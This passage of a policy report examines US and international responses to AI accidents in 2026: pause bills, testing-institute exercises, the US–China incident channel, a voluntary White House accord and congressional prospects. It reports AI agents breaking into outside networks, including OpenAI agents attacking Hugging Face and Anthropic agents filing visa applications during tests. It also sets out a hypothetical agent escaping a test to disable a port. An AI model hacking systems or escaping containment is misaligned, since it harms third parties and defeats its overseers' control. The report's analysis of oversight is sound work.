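The Sanders–Casar bill is a blunt response to that danger. Its pause would cover even a model trained with as much computing power as GPT-4, which was released in 2023. According to The Standard, the bill would stop developers from fine-tuning covered systems. Unless the text makes an exception, a company that found a dangerous behavior in a model already in use might be unable to remove it through further training.

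Ending the pause also depends on the government staffing a new department and writing its rules. Opponents could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department, and a hurried administration could end it by writing weak rules. The bill would be easier to defend if it specified the safety results developers must achieve before resuming.

Critics add that a pause in the United States would let foreign developers catch up. CAISI found that a Chinese open-weight model was only about four months behind an American one in cyber skills, which somewhat supports this objection. The objection is less persuasive against a short pause after a serious accident, because that might delay a developer by a few weeks. The FRONTIER Act would already allow such a pause for a single company, because its emergency orders can suspend development as well as release.

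Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill, reportedly plans a narrower one, according to Crowell & Moring. It would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place, so developers could continue most other work. That is a better target than every model above 10^25 operations, but the ban would need a reliable test for recursive self-improvement, and a developer might have to build the model before anyone could test it.

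## Work with other countries, 2023 to 2026

Even the strictest of these bills would give the United States little control over a developer in Beijing, whose agents could break into an American network as easily as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Since 2023 the United States has worked with friendly governments on how to test models and describe accidents. In 2026 it also agreed with China to exchange warnings about serious incidents. These arrangements are all voluntary, and none of them lets one country's officials inspect a laboratory in another.

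### The network of testing institutes

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) gathered its foreign counterparts in San Francisco and founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which does not include China. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025).

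In the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers tried out their methods on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They gave it academic questions, tested it in several languages and checked whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. Minor differences in how a team ran a test could change the result, so a British score is of little use to an American official until both sides have agreed on such details.

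In early 2025 the network tried to get harmful answers out of two other open-weight models in ten languages. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, so a company that tests only in English could miss failures that its foreign customers will encounter. A third exercise, later that year, covered the risk that AI agents might leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The participants focused on how to test agents and did not try to rank them. Their published account lists every member of the network except the United States as a participant.

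After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, while the headline of MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) drew attention to the removal of "safety". According to the UK announcement, Britain became the network's coordinator. The United States had been its first chair.

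The new name fits the members' earlier work, since all three exercises were about measurement. CAISI is still a member. The network has since agreed on a list of good practices and open questions for automated tests, which NIST published in the United States as *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. But the network has no scheme for reporting accidents, so if a Japanese hospital found a dangerous fault in an American model, Japan's government would have to tell the US government some other way.

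### Common definitions and technical standards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has done more work on accidents themselves. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss.

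The definition is broader than "accident" as used in this report because it includes deliberate misuse. The word "use" also covers systems that do damage while working as designed, such as Amazon's search engine when it promoted vaccine misinformation.

In December 2024, a group of governments working through the OECD approved a reporting format to go with the definitions. The OECD published it as *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). According to the OECD, the format has 29 criteria, and each country can adapt it to its own law. Two agencies using the format could recognise the same fault in separate reports. If an Australian and an American regulator each described a failing medical model in their own terms, they might not notice the connection.

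The State Department represents the United States at the OECD. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* names Elham Tabassi, a senior NIST official for much of that period, as one of four co-chairs of the expert group behind the format. But no federal law requires companies or agencies to follow the format, and NHTSA keeps its own crash form.

Technical standards come mainly from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), one of the routes Arnold and Toner suggested in 2021. The American National Standards Institute, a private nonprofit, represents the United States on the committee and runs its secretariat. NIST staff help write the American positions, along with companies and academics, but NIST does not control the vote.

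Three of the committee's documents are relevant to accidents. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI, and outside auditors can certify organisations that follow it. A certificate is evidence of an orderly process, but little evidence that any particular product is safe. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI in safety functions, such as the controls that shut down a dangerous machine, and would be the most useful of the three to the chemical plant in Arnold and Toner's chlorine scenario. All three are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

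### The summits and the American turn

The United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, after Trump had returned to office, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

The United States then declined to sign the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which about 60 countries supported, including China. Britain also declined, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security, so refusing to sign was not simply a rejection of safety. The statement contained few commitments that would have prevented an accident. American leaders had changed what they were willing to say in public, but NIST's testers kept working with their British colleagues.

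A year later, at the summit in New Delhi, the American delegation did sign the declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries. The declaration was non-binding and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI". Trump took the same position in November 2026, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

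The administration has been more willing to deal with one rival directly than to join rules for everyone.

### Washington and Beijing, from Geneva to the incident channel

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to talk about AI risks when they met in California in November 2023. The first session, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. American officials said they had raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, while China said its envoys had rebuked the United States over "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed fears of runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls on chips (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw American proposals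 for limits as "a trap".

According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States also sent technical experts to the talks, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. In the view of Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the talks as one part of stabilizing the overall relationship, whereas the Americans came to discuss national security and technology.

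In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not bar AI from the warning systems that inform such a decision, and it would not cover Arnold and Toner's Bering Strait scenario, in which an American system fires conventional interceptors by mistake.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in spring 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold a dialogue on AI. On 20 September, a team led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng's delegation in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security (LB.ua, *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ*, 2026). Earlier that month,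 *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had described plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI, but Bessent said the New York meeting also covered trade.

After the presidents met in Washington later that week, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

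The governments describe the arrangement differently. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's statement called the arrangement the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Bessent presents it as protection against security threats. In a May statement about the agreement to talk, published on the Chinese government website, China's Foreign Ministry also spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. Beijing will be disappointed if it expects the dialogue to ease its access to technology. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met again, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips.

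Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. If that conversation counts, the governments met their deadline. It is unclear whether officials also held a working session of the dialogue, and the main published accounts of the summit do not mention one. Before the summit, Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

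Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting also differ. Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That would go well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024, but VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi urged both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention armed forces. The administration has also not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

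On 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

The plan for the channel is nearly as vague. The September announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify a message or what a message should contain (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

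### What a hotline can and cannot do

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It carried text, which gave each side time to translate and think. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it. Moscow might have mistaken the aircraft for an American attack on Egypt, so Johnson used the hotline to explain that they were only going to investigate.

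An AI channel could serve the same purpose. If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American developer, broke into a Chinese port's network and stopped the cranes, Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers. The United States could use the channel to tell them within an hour that nobody ordered the attack, that the developer is shutting the agent down, and which network addresses to block in the meantime.

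The message could not prove its own claim, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. In 1967, Soviet ships shadowing the American fleet could watch what the aircraft did. Chinese engineers could see what the agent did inside the port's network, but not what instructions it had received in California.

A hotline also depends on somebody choosing to use it. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and radiation detectors in Sweden raised the alarm two days later. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their military officials met in early November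 2026 to work on crisis communication, which is relevant to AI accidents because a serious one might first look like a military attack.

A more basic problem for the AI channel is that Washington may have nothing to report. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to trace it to its own agents, and even then no federal rule required it to tell the government. If the victim had been Chinese, American officials might have spent that week denying, in good faith, any involvement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. China already has a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI, so the gap is larger in the United States. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the leaders'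 support produces "a channel rather than a process" if there are no agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds.

### Are accidents easier to agree on?

Neither the United States nor China gains from an accident, so they should find accident prevention easier to discuss than chips, spying or military advantage. Cold War agreements offer some support for this. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents, which both the United States and China later joined. Similarly, in 2026 Trump and Xi were able to agree on an incident channel while their dispute over chips was getting worse.

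In Geneva, however, the Chinese delegation did not see the American warnings about runaway AI as common ground. Both governments became more willing to cooperate after they saw what Mythos could do, which suggests that shared alarm helps more than the subject itself. The results so far have been easy to agree on partly because they commit neither side to much. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September outcome may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

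A harder objection is that an incident report reveals what a country's models can do and where its defences are weak. How much it reveals depends on what goes into it. For the accident at the port, the choices might look like this:

| In the warning | How it would help China | What it would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Time, target and network addresses | Engineers could block the agent | Little, since the port's own records would show much of it |
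| The software flaw the agent used | The port could close the hole | A way into any other network that has not been patched |
| The model's abilities | Officials could judge how far the damage might spread | How advanced the developer's unreleased work is |
| The agent's instructions and full records | The best evidence that nobody ordered the attack | How the developer trains and contains its agents |

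The US government would be least willing to share the evidence most likely to convince the Chinese government. The objection is therefore strong against a channel for investigating causes, but much weaker against one for urgent warnings, which need only the information in the first row. It is weaker still when the developer has published its own account. For example, Chinese officials could read the public reports by OpenAI and METR on the Hugging Face attack.

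The governments could begin with that minimum. They could agree to send a warning whenever an AI agent gets into a network in the other country without authorization, which Triolo thinks is the likely trigger, or when an accident threatens lives, for example by shutting down a hospital. Regular test messages would keep the staff in practice, as hourly ones did on the Moscow line. Officials could then decide in each crisis whether calming it was worth disclosing more.

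## The voluntary accord, the task force and the incoming Congress

American officials could warn Beijing about an escaped agent only if its developer told them first. In autumn 2026 the White House chose to keep relying on developers' promises. On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page accord on AI safety controls. Five days later he announced a task force to advise on what the government should do. In November voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and many of those Democrats want binding rules.

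### The text of the accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the voluntary commitments of 2023.

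Each signatory promises four layers of "controls and audits". In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they are:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
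2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal and outside reviewers and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The first layer appears to be a response to the attack on Hugging Face. It applies during training, a stage that the June order on testing largely doesn't cover.

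The board committee could also matter, because under the accord an engineer's safety warning could reach independent directors as well as executives. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. But directors might also decide to carry on despite such a warning, and the accord does not require a company to tell the government or the victim about an accident.

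The accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could hire auditors who apply very different tests, and both could report that their controls work. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", also sets no deadline or penalty.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write shared standards. Such standards would help, but competitors who agree on how they will work risk antitrust suits. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord does not protect the companies from such suits.

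The accord's last lines say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### The first deadlines

Nine weeks later, on 3 December, officials met the signatories' representatives and announced several dated milestones for the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

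These deadlines improve on a text that had none, although there is still no penalty for missing one. The auditors are due a month before the standards they might audit against, which is an awkward order. The White House also called the standards "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own.

Outsiders could easily check whether companies had met the first deadline if every company named its auditor. Judging the auditors' quality is harder, but laws California enacted in October may help. Crowell & Moring reports that the laws create a process to validate AI auditors.

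### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and appointed Jay Clayton to lead it. Clayton is the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, while Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

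The White House has released little about the group's mandate, so most public details come from press reports of its charter. The Force is to examine risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, along with threats to biosecurity. It has 120 days to report, so the deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. The report should also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times.

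Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the task force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing AI risk. Under its charter, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the task force is to review how the government now learns of hacks and breaches and recommend a stronger response using existing legal powers. The White House could extend the task force's work beyond 120 days or hand its functions to an agency.

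For accidents, the most important item in the reported charter is whether the law should require AI developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Clayton has shown some interest in this, saying on 17 October that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that a company was responsible if its product hacked a website. In one case he cited, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A reporting duty limited to deaths and large losses would miss useful warnings like this one, in which nobody was hurt.

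The task force cannot impose a reporting duty. Trump could try to revive Biden's approach under the Defense Production Act, though it would raise the same legal doubts. Agencies could also write reporting terms into their contracts with AI companies. A general duty on developers would need a statute, so a recommendation limited to existing legal powers would leave most of the reporting gap in place.

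MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Kupor, Clayton's vice chair, went a little further than the accord. He suggested that outside auditors report to company boards, while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he said. Officials would need access to a company's records to verify an audit, and the accord does not give them that access.

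Democrats doubt that the Force will produce much. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wondered if it was a public relations exercise. The criticism is partly premature, since the report is not due until February. Trahan's point about durability will still apply even if the report is good, because Trump or a later president can disband the Force at any time.

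On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead it under Attorney General Todd Blanche, and it is to work with Clayton. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its targets are foreign governments and the groups they sponsor, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. Its mandate therefore covers misuse. A prosecutor might stretch "fraud" to cover a developer that lied about its safety controls, but an agent that escapes by accident falls outside the stated purpose. This task force is separate from the one that Trump's December 2025 order directed the department to set up to challenge state AI laws.

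### Self-policing or statute

Speed is the best argument for the accord. The signatories could have outside auditors at work in January 2027, more than two years before the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers would probably report. Companies also know their own systems far better than officials do. If a new kind of agent makes an old control useless, a developer can replace it the same day without asking Congress to amend a law.

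A statute that relies on measures such as training compute can go out of date quickly, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a regulator could keep updating those measures well (*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025).

But unlike the White House, they want a statute that covers large AI developers as companies, whatever models they are building. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, although their products also change fast. Congress could set lasting duties, such as outside audits and accident reporting, and leave the technical detail to an agency or standards bodies. A law would therefore need careful drafting to stay adaptable, but the need for adaptability is a weak reason not to pass one.

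Clayton's own comparisons also support the case for a statute. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he has cited the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk, and aviation as an industry where the government promoted growth and safety together. All of these depend on compulsory powers. Airlines must follow safety rules, and listed companies publish their risks because Congress required it after the 1929 crash.

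Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) observe in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that OpenAI and Anthropic have avoided much of that disclosure by staying private. They worry more about commercial pressure than about runaway machines, but the gap they describe also matters for accidents. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while OpenAI has postponed its own listing. Investors in a listed company would get regular reports on such risks, but the accord gives no similar right to people whose computers an agent might attack.

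The administration also says existing law is enough. Clayton cites consumer protection and product liability law, and Kupor cites companies' ordinary legal responsibilities. But those laws apply mostly after harm has occurred, and they fit the Hugging Face attack poorly.

The accord is worth keeping as a trial. If the auditors find serious faults and the companies fix them, Congress will know which checks are worth putting into law. The case for legal requirements will be stronger if the companies miss their January deadlines or hide the findings. Waiting for the trial's results before requiring incident reports makes no sense, because the accord doesn't cover such reports and so can't show whether voluntary reporting would work.

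### Who will handle AI in the new Congress

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Many voters were angry about data centres' effects on electricity prices, water and land, so that figure does not show support for any particular safety bill. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

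Bills on the subject are already spread across several committees. The FRONTIER Act is before House Energy and Commerce, the Kill Switch Act is before House Homeland Security, and the AI LEAD Act is before Senate Judiciary. House Science has approved the bill to write CAISI into law. Each committee knows part of the problem, but the emergency powers in the first two bills conflict, and neither bill's committee can resolve the conflict alone.

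A special committee on AI could do that work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against creating one, to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee with the House, but he lost the Democratic leadership vote to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not taken a position.

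Committee leaders object to a select committee partly to protect their own jurisdiction, but they also have a practical point. Existing committees have staff, experience and the power to send bills to the floor. A select committee has only the powers its chamber gives it, and might spend months hiring investigators while others wrote the laws. It would be most useful if it were brief and had a narrow task, such as investigating the 2026 incidents and proposing how to combine the rival bills.

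House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. It has more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions or an attacker compromises it, the caucus plans to ask its contacts in industry, government and intelligence what happened and advise Congress on a response. As an informal group, the caucus cannot issue subpoenas, so it will learn only what those contacts choose to tell it.

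Two senators have published frameworks that could shape new bills. Maria Cantwell of Washington wants developers to report material safety and security incidents promptly. These include loss of control over agents, dangerous cyber abilities, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement. Her framework would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring anyone to show that people had nearly died.

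Mark Warner of Virginia, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, released a broader framework in July. It includes the NIST-led testing process described earlier and an AI AGENT Act, which would let verified agents use major online platforms if they act in consumers' best interests and protect sensitive data. Verification could also make it easier to trace a misbehaving agent to its owner, which is still a problem for RubyGems. Warner criticised Trump for responding to the risks by renaming the technology and asking companies to regulate themselves, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Tổng thống Mỹ đổi tên AI thành "siêu trí tuệ"*.

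Some new members want to go further. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan proposes an independent AI safety agency, mandatory breach reporting and a ban on superintelligence. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and will represent a San Francisco district in the House, wants independently verified safety standards with fines for violations.

### What could still pass in December

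The outgoing Congress sits until early January, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and the other bills and start again in committee.

At the start of December, limits on chip exports had the best chance of passing. Members of Congress were negotiating over language for the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions. A scandal over the private life of Nvidia's chief executive and the company's China business had increased the pressure for limits. These might slow Chinese developers but would not make American models safer.

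Two smaller measures matter more for accidents. The defence bill could renew the law on sharing information about cyber threats, which the Gold Eagle clearinghouse depends on and which is due to expire on 11 December. The House could also vote on the Science Committee's package, which would give CAISI a basis in law. Neither measure would require developers to report accidents or accept audits.

### What needs the president's signature

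From January, Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican help, but they need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Trump could then veto it. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favour, that would require at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The 2020 Initiative Act became law over a Trump veto, but only as a small part of a defence bill.

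| Step | President's signature | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Require incident reports, audits or shutdown powers | Needed, unless Congress overrides a veto | Bind developers |
| Establish CAISI in law or raise its budget | Needed, unless Congress overrides a veto | Protect the centre from closure by a Commerce secretary, or pay for more tests |
| Hold hearings and issue subpoenas | Not needed | Obtain records and testimony |
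| Create a select or joint committee | Not needed if the chambers act by resolution | Concentrate staff and investigations |
| Ask the GAO for an audit | Not needed | Check how agencies use AI and follow their own rules |
| Refuse to confirm a nominee | Not needed; the Senate decides | Press an agency to change course |

Subpoenas are the strongest tool Congress can use alone. A committee could demand OpenAI's internal safety warnings, the model-review framework that the White House will not publish, or the first audits under the accord. It could get the companies' documents more easily than the White House's, because the administration could claim executive privilege and fight for months in court. A company that defied a subpoena would risk being held in contempt, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute.

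Subpoenaing the audits could make them less informative, because companies that expect every report to reach a televised hearing may choose lenient auditors or ask them to put less in writing. A committee could reduce that risk by reading routine reports in private and holding public hearings when a company had ignored a serious finding. A subpoena also yields one company's records of past events, whereas a reporting law would require companies to keep providing records.

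A law on incident reporting probably has the best chance of getting Trump's signature. His task force is considering the idea, Cantwell and Trahan want it, and Moran, a Republican, has already written a bill. The accord's four layers could become law next, since Trump and the six companies accepted when they signed it that this might happen one day. The companies would probably ask for preemption of state laws in return. Trump objects to shutdown powers, so they will be much harder to enact unless another accident changes his mind or the minds of enough Republicans.
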